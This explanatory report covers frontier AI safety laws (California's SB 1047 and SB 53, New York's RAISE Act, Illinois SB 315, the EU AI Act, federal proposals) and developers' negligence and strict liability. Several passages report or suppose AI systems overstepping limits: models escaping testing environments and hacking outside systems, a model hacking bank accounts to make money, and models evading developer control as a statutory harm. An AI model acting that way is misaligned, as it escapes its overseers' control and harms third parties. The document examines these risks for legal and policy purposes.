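# The duty of care on frontier AI developers and the research exemptions in AI safety law

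## Frontier AI models and the laws written for them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computing power than a threshold set by law. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the usual examples. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels have drafted rules for the few companies that build such models. The American rules are meant to prevent disasters that kill or injure dozens of people or cause hundreds of millions of dollars or more in damage.

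The laws impose quite different obligations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. The state laws that followed mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In September 2026, the duty of care came up again in talks among US senators. These debates also include a dispute over whether universities, safety testers and companies' own laboratories should have the same obligations when doing research as a company selling a product.

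### Training, weights and release

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random. The developer's computers give the model a passage of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many trillions of words, the model can write code or explain a chemical reaction, though no one programmed either skill into it. Developers learn what a new model can do largely by testing it after training, so it is hard to tell beforehand how much care they need to take with it.

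Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It usually takes far less computing than the original training, and companies use it to teach a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Someone else with a copy of the weights can use it to undo the refusals. A model's abilities also change when people connect it to a web browser or build it into other software, even though the weights stay the same. The final text of the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses the term "post-training modification" for all of these changes.

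Anyone who obtains a model's weights and has the hardware can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer. Once the weights are published, the company cannot take them back, and theft has much the same result. SB 1047 would therefore have required developers to report the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm.

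Legislators measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (additions and multiplications) the computers perform. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in the three state laws. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity. Real training runs stay well below the theoretical maximum, so several weeks is more realistic. California's later law, SB 53, also counts the operations used in the developer's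 subsequent fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full law.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing it with a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Anything the company does with the model in-house, whether or not it later releases the model, is internal use. This use can be extensive, because engineers at these companies write code and run experiments with unreleased models.

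A model can also do harm at this stage. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, speaking in support of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, cited an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and reached outside systems. Her remarks appear in Representative Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

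The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, counted a developer's use of a model as deployment unless the use was for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this with California's definition. Even so, both states require the larger developers to explain how they assess and manage the catastrophic risk that comes from using their own models internally.

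### Why legislators single out the largest models

One reason is that these models are general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that a frontier model could help cure a disease or design the next pandemic. The same skill serves both purposes and tends to grow with the scale of training. The legislature's findings in SB 1047 were blunter, stating that future models might help create and spread biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons.

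Another reason to limit these laws to frontier developers is the cost to smaller companies. SB 53's findings state the aim of tracking serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin of Florida made the same case for the FRONTIER Act, which he said covers only a "handful of companies". A threshold based on computing power is also practical because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

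Computing power is only a proxy for danger, though, as the California legislature more or less acknowledged in SB 53. In its findings, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

Legislators also had little evidence to work from, because they were writing about disasters that had not yet happened. The committee's staff quoted a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that early measures may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities advance suddenly. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he refused a solution that lacked an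 empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

The American texts use two terms for what they are meant to prevent. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first signed use "critical harm", which means the harm itself. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to such a harm. A developer can therefore create a catastrophic risk even if no harm results.

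SB 1047 set the threshold for harm at "mass casualties" without specifying a number. Damage of at least $500 million would also have met the threshold if it resulted from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime committed by a model with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, only mass casualties would have counted. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

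The RAISE Act as signed replaced the vague phrase with a threshold of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, all from a single incident. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, also used 100 people. Summaries often reduce these tests to a count of deaths, but they all count serious injuries equally.

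The differences would affect how real incidents are classified. If a model acting on its own attacked a power grid and caused $700 million of damage with no casualties, the attack would be a critical harm under SB 1047 but would fall short of the thresholds in the original RAISE Act and SB 53. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and its release seriously injured 60 people, the incident would meet SB 53's threshold but not the original RAISE Act's. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether 60 injuries were mass casualties.

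New York's 100-person figure no longer applies, because the March 2026 amendment repealed the signed text and adopted California's test. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck's chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. Neither state counts a fall in share value as property damage, so stock-market losses after an incident do not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

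Size alone is not enough. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act the harm has to come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

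Evading control is a later addition. Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act listed it as a separate route to critical harm, though both counted the escape of a model's weights as a possible safety incident.

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a model that repeats information already public in much the same form, or one that is part of a larger piece of software and does not contribute materially to the harm. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and most of the harms that dominate public argument about AI. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that SB 53 targets catastrophe rather than bias, misinformation or loss of privacy.

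The European Union's AI Act uses a broader concept, "systemic risk". It sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, and it covers serious effects on public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Comparisons between the EU and the American states are therefore only approximate.

### The texts and where they stand

The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor (*California Senate Bill 1047*). He then convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 supplied the principles for SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. By then, New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier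 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended act closely tracks California's. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect".

Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). In a commentary for George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, Dunne (2026) writes that the three state laws share definitions and appear intentionally coordinated. California contributed transparency, New York added incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added the outside audit.

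| Text | Place | Status | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training; yearly outside audits |
| SB 53 | California | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models at release; report serious incidents |
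| RAISE Act | New York | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports and registration with a new state office |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026; most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit |
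| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | For the most capable models: evaluate them, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| FRONTIER Act | US House of Representatives | Sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, in tiers by size of developer |
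| Duty-of-care talks | US Senate | Stalled by 29 September 2026, before any bipartisan bill | Design models so as to prevent catastrophic risks; show the government reasonable precautions |

Two of the dates come from law firms' client notes. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date of the New York law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the delay for Illinois's audits. Wilson Sonsini adds that Illinois's framework duty is also delayed, so throughout 2027 the Illinois law will require less than its summary suggests.

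The federal entries could change the standing of all the other U.S. entries. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, whose provisions on frontier models closely follow the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors want one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk instead of differing state rules. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. If Congress passed the bill in that form, developers might owe similar duties to the federal government instead of the states.

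The Senate talks went further on substance. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September 2026 that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a statutory duty of care. Negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block the release of a model it deemed unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Part of the measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

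By the following week, the plan allowed the commerce secretary to demand proof of reasonable steps and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". President Trump, however, suggested that he would not sign new rules. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

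## What reasonable care requires

American courts have interpreted the word "reasonable", which the senators' plan used, for well over a century, mostly in deciding who pays for accidents. Accident cases fall under tort law, which lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever caused the harm for money, called damages. Negligence, the most general tort, makes people and companies pay for injuries they carelessly cause. Courts would probably apply their past negligence decisions to a bill that used the words "reasonable care", unless legislators defined the words differently.

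### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win a negligence case, the injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove all of the following:

- the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care;
- the defendant breached the duty by taking less care than the standard demanded;
- the breach caused the injury;
- the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

English law has much the same list. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on English law, sees no conceptual reason why courts cannot apply these principles to harm from AI.

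Whether a duty exists is a separate question from how much care it requires. The AI policy group Fathom describes the duty as a legal obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm and notes that the standard of care can vary with the facts. A driver owes a duty to pedestrians on every trip, but breaches it only by driving worse than a careful driver would. In an American court, the judge usually decides whether there was a duty, and the jury decides whether the defendant met the standard.

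Sometimes a developer owes no duty of care, and then it is not liable in negligence even if it was careless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. He explains that the customer cannot recover from the developer in negligence under existing law, because people owe a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. He wants courts to extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. This gap in the duty matters less for catastrophes, because the state laws define catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, physical injuries and property damage, which the ordinary duty covers.

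Causation may be harder to prove. The plaintiff must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives someone dangerous advice, the plaintiff must show that the tests would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the developer would have seen the problem and held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that the opacity of AI models will often make this impossible. Some victims may never learn that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses it to steal their bank login, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

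### How courts judge a breach

Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction contains no list of precautions and no formula, so lawyers on both sides argue about what the defendant could have foreseen, what a precaution would have cost, and what others in the same business do.

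Reasonable care depends first on foreseeability, because no one can guard against a danger that a careful person would not have thought of. A developer might say that its model did something nobody expected, and modern models often do. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, replies that developers cause much of this unpredictability themselves by prioritising accuracy and efficiency over making models people can understand. Courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether there was a duty, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the injury was too remote from the breach. Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement in the plaintiff's favour, most urgently when courts decide whether there was a duty.

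That reform may be less necessary than it sounds. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. Their own publications would undercut the first defence anyway. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point. California has also passed a law that stops defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

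Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how to weigh a precaution in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sunk with its cargo while the attendant was ashore. Under Hand's test, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). He concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so for them P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

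Industry custom is easier to prove than a probability. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if other companies in the industry take a precaution and the defendant does not, courts treat the omission as strong evidence of negligence. Following custom also helps a defendant, but it does not settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings, but tug owners did not generally supply receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

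The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* matters for frontier AI because the industry consists of a handful of competing companies. If they all dropped the same safety test to save time, their common practice would not excuse any of them. An injured person may still find it hard to learn what the industry custom is. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could go further than the common law and penalise a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that even one comparable developer had used.

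In malpractice cases, courts mostly measure a doctor against the accepted practice of the profession and leave less room than usual for a jury's own view of what was sensible. Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) and Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) propose such a professional standard for AI developers. It would spare juries some technical judgments. But medicine has licences, long training and a large body of settled practice, and frontier AI has little of this so far. A professional standard adopted now would give the leading companies considerable power to decide what counts as careful.

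### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose a developer can install a safeguard for $20 million that would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.3 percentage points. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of 0.003 × $10 billion, or $30 million, so under Hand's comparison the developer must install it. The developer may leave it out if the cut is below 0.2 points. At 0.1 points, for example, the safeguard would prevent only $10 million of expected loss.

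A court can check the cost of the safeguard against engineers' salaries and computing bills. The 0.3% figure is much harder to establish. Car insurers can estimate the chance of a crash from the records of millions of drivers, but no AI disaster of this size has happened, so the developer would have to calculate the figure from guesses. It might guess that there is a 5% chance that a capable attacker tries to use the model, a 20% chance that the model makes the difference between failure and success, and a 30% chance that the safeguard would stop such an attack. Multiplying these gives 0.3%. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the second guess should be 20% or 7%, but at 7% the result is about 0.1%, which reverses the legal answer.

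The loss is also uncertain, since a $10 billion estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten. And the $20 million understates the burden if the safeguard hinders legitimate work, for example by refusing a vaccine researcher's questions. The lost benefit of that work is part of the burden in Hand's formula, so a safeguard that costs little to build may still impose a large one.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and California's jury instruction does not mention it. Jurors also judge the risk after the harm has happened, when a small probability tends to look larger than it did beforehand. Lawyers at trial would probably spend less time on whether the figure was 0.3 or 0.1 than on whether the developer had tried to find out, what its own safety staff had advised, and whether a rival had installed the safeguard. These facts are easier to prove, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the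 precaution was worth its cost. A company that documents a poor decision thoroughly may look more careful than it was.

### The duty developers already owe

Everyone, including software developers, already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a statute removes it, and points out that no law shields software in general. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer of the California bill, said in 2024 that developers could already be liable for failing to take reasonable care and that the bill would make the obligation clearer. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

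In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described three situations in which a developer might well be liable under existing law. In one, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. In another, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the last, a company releases a model without proper safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. Ramakrishnan recounts a real escape in July 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out and hacked into another company's online database.

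A developer that wanted to know its exposure to liability in advance would still find the law unclear. Each state has its own tort law, and states may disagree most about a developer's liability for what criminals do with its model. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer from the research institute RAND, is intended for developers and policymakers who want to understand and reduce that exposure.

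Courts have begun to hear cases, but these concern individual deaths and threats rather than catastrophes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss the claims, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from the plaintiff's side by the Center for Humane Technology. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

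The California case *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by a teenager's family in August 2025, shows more clearly how the two sides argue about breach. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch a day ahead of Google. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, that the model passed, and that it took reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan notes that many other complaints against OpenAI make similar allegations about rushed testing. These are allegations. To hold OpenAI liable, a court would also have to find that better testing would have prevented the teenager's death.

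In April 2026, OpenAI lost an attempt to halt a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg found that a similar suit in state court did not displace the federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). His ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute, not whether OpenAI had been negligent. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he also observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew of. Risks to the user and risks to other people may therefore need separate proof.

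Plaintiffs have also tried more specialised forms of negligence. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, or handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. A woman sued because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds negligent undertaking, a claim against someone who takes on a protective task and does it badly.

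Both complaints also claim strict product liability, which in some cases does not depend on carelessness. State courts have not settled whether an AI model is legally a product. Even if it is, Ramakrishnan points out, product liability would not cover damage a model does while the developer is using it internally or after a thief has copied its weights, but negligence covers both.

### The case for strict liability

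Some legal scholars prefer strict liability to negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a blasting company whose rubble hits a passer-by and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

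The $20 million example shows the attraction of strict liability. A strictly liable developer pays the $10 billion if the harm occurs, whether or not it installed the safeguard. It therefore has a reason to estimate the safeguard's effect as accurately as it can, and no court has to decide afterwards whether 0.3 or 0.1 was right. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his position, faults current law for requiring proof of negligence and for greatly limiting punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

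According to Ramakrishnan, Weil has since argued in a 2026 manuscript that a negligence claim fails if current science cannot predict or prevent a model's behaviour, because courts look for a particular safety measure the defendant should have taken and in such a case there is none. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball that flew out of the ground, a judge wrote that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan's position is stronger as a matter of doctrine, although a jury would have to be willing to say that a popular product should not exist.

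Courts cannot collect compensation for harms too large for anyone to pay, such as human extinction or a pandemic that bankrupts the developer. Weil would therefore have courts charge developers for the risk of such disasters in smaller cases, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes limited damage in a way that could have ended in disaster. In a hypothetical case, if conduct that did $5 million of damage also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected catastrophic loss would be $1 billion, or two hundred times the compensation. Courts could not readily do this now, since they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

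In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. By February 2026, he was proposing that the required insurance increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to an advertisement for one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026).

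### Objections and replies

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while the developer receives only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often, including when people have ordinary questions. Under a negligence rule, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had balanced the risk of self-harm sensibly against the value of answering. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. But a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would collect it and still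 save money by refusing. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers, and it is hard to imagine a legislature designing that.

Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would meet part of the objection, but courts may still resist. They are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they generally do not apply the rule to a company that sells a dangerous thing to someone else. It is also unclear which capabilities would qualify. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably would, but a model that finds weaknesses in complicated code is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could separate such cases only by weighing risks against benefits, which they already do in negligence.

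Both rules have a problem when developers can't pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures if the developer can lose no more than it owns.

| Regime | Cost | Chance of harm that remains | Expected loss prevented, for everyone | Expected loss prevented, for the developer |
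|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $3 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $3.8 billion | $95 million |

Under Hand's comparison, reasonable care requires the comprehensive regime, because the last $150 million of spending prevents another $800 million of expected loss. A strictly liable developer that cared only about money would choose the basic regime, because moving up to the advanced one would cost it $40 million more and save it $25 million.

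Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing. The basic regime costs $10 million and leaves an expected loss of $50 million, for a total of $60 million. If the developer expected courts to accept the advanced regime as reasonable, it would spend $50 million on that regime and avoid liability. But avoiding liability would not justify spending $200 million on the comprehensive regime. If courts required that regime, the advanced one would give no protection and the developer would return to the basic one. On his numbers, then, the advantage of negligence is real but limited, and it depends on courts requiring less care than Hand's comparison implies. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under either rule.

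Compulsory insurance is supposed to help here, since an insurer with its own money at stake would charge a careless developer more. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurance can cover the worst cases, because insurers usually cap what they will pay and may refuse a risk that is both enormous and impossible to estimate. Weil intends punitive damages for these uninsurable risks, but he acknowledges that they would give developers a strong incentive to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, which may do little to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk.

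Courts may lack the expertise to decide what reasonable care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges and juries could turn to industry standards and expert witnesses, but that many of the leading researchers have close ties to the companies. Ramakrishnan adds that several of the main independent testing organisations employ former staff of the frontier laboratories and need the companies' permission to examine their models. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a careful developer does. Weil's punitive damages would raise a harder question, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never occurred and decide which precautions would have reduced it.

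Ramakrishnan instead proposes changing negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide or by stealing, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. The change would help plaintiffs who cannot afford experts, and developers would still have a reason to invest in safety. It would be less useful after an attack in which the model did what a skilled user asked, because the model would not have clearly malfunctioned.

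Liability can also discourage developers from learning about their own models. A test that reveals a danger gives a future plaintiff useful evidence, and a company that ignored the result may face punitive damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that strict liability might remove the incentive to avoid testing. Ramakrishnan is sceptical, because under both strict liability and negligence a company gains when nobody can prove that its model caused the harm. For example, a developer that publishes its weights keeps no log of what users do, so victims of a cyberattack may never trace the attack to that model. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a jury may find the decision to publish careless.

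There is little evidence on how much any of these rules would change what developers do. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, call the effectiveness of legal and policy measures uncertain, and consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ones. Weil and Ramakrishnan both accept that liability after the fact has limits, but they disagree about how much AI governance should rely on it. Weil wants it at the centre. Ramakrishnan suggested in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he wanted government bodies or independent experts with legal power to check developers' precautions before any harm occurs.

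## How strict a duty California proposed in SB 1047

California lawmakers had tried to set up checks of this kind with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The legislature amended the bill ten times before sending it to the governor, going by the dates on its June text and in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Every draft relied on the word "reasonable", but the drafts would have required quite different amounts of care.

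### The positive safety determination

Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, a developer had to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make it significantly easier to create a mass-casualty weapon, carry out a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage or cause a similar disaster. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what outside experts could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, so a model that merely refused dangerous requests would not have passed.

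Few developers could have promised this about a model they had not yet trained. The text offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than a model already known to be safe, and be no more capable overall. The safe model could be one outside the bill that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that already had a determination. In 2024 the shortcut would have helped hardly anyone, because the largest models were thought to have used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have mattered more once models that reached the threshold became common.

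A developer that made the determination would certify it, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, and would then be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it would first have to secure the weights, build a way to shut the model down, follow all relevant guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a hazardous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm if it did. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not start training. After training, it would have to test the model to see whether it could now make the determination.

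Under the April text, a developer that made a good-faith error still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the other duties. A developer that had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk could not rely on its determination. A risk counted as foreseeable if a comparable developer or a recognised safety body had identified it by the time of release. A developer might therefore make a sensible determination and later be unable to rely on it because a comparable developer had identified a new risk before release.

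Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22, arguing that a developer can judge a model only by training it, but the bill forbade training until the developer had done so. Legislative staff replied in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), that the bill required a developer only to decide whether it could make the determination, and that most developers probably could not. The staff had the better reading, because a developer that failed the very strict test lost an exemption but could still train under the bill's ordinary duties, which already used the milder phrases "reasonable assurance" and "unreasonable risk".

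### The limited duty exemption

By 5 June 2024, legislators had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. To claim it under the California Legislature's text of that date, a developer had to provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, instead of excluding that possibility. Legislators also added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

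A developer could still claim the exemption before training, or after training on the basis of tests. It still sent its certification to the Frontier Model Division, giving its reasons under penalty of perjury. Developers without an exemption now had to swear to their annual certificates too. Legislators kept the rule on good-faith errors. They also stated that an honest error, once reported, did not make an exemption unreasonable, which resolved a conflict that Senate staff had noticed.

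The perjury clause caused much of the alarm about the bill. Perjury means swearing to something one knows to be false, so an honest misjudgement would not have qualified. But according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, some critics claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe and could go to prison for any mistake in the proof. Even without that risk, a chief technology officer might reasonably have wanted legal advice before swearing to the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

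### Reasonable assurance for every covered model

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption at its hearing on 18 June. Its staff explained in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that they found it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists", which conceded part of the Chamber of Commerce's point. They also thought the exemption contradicted the bill's premise, because if models above a certain size are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them from every duty.

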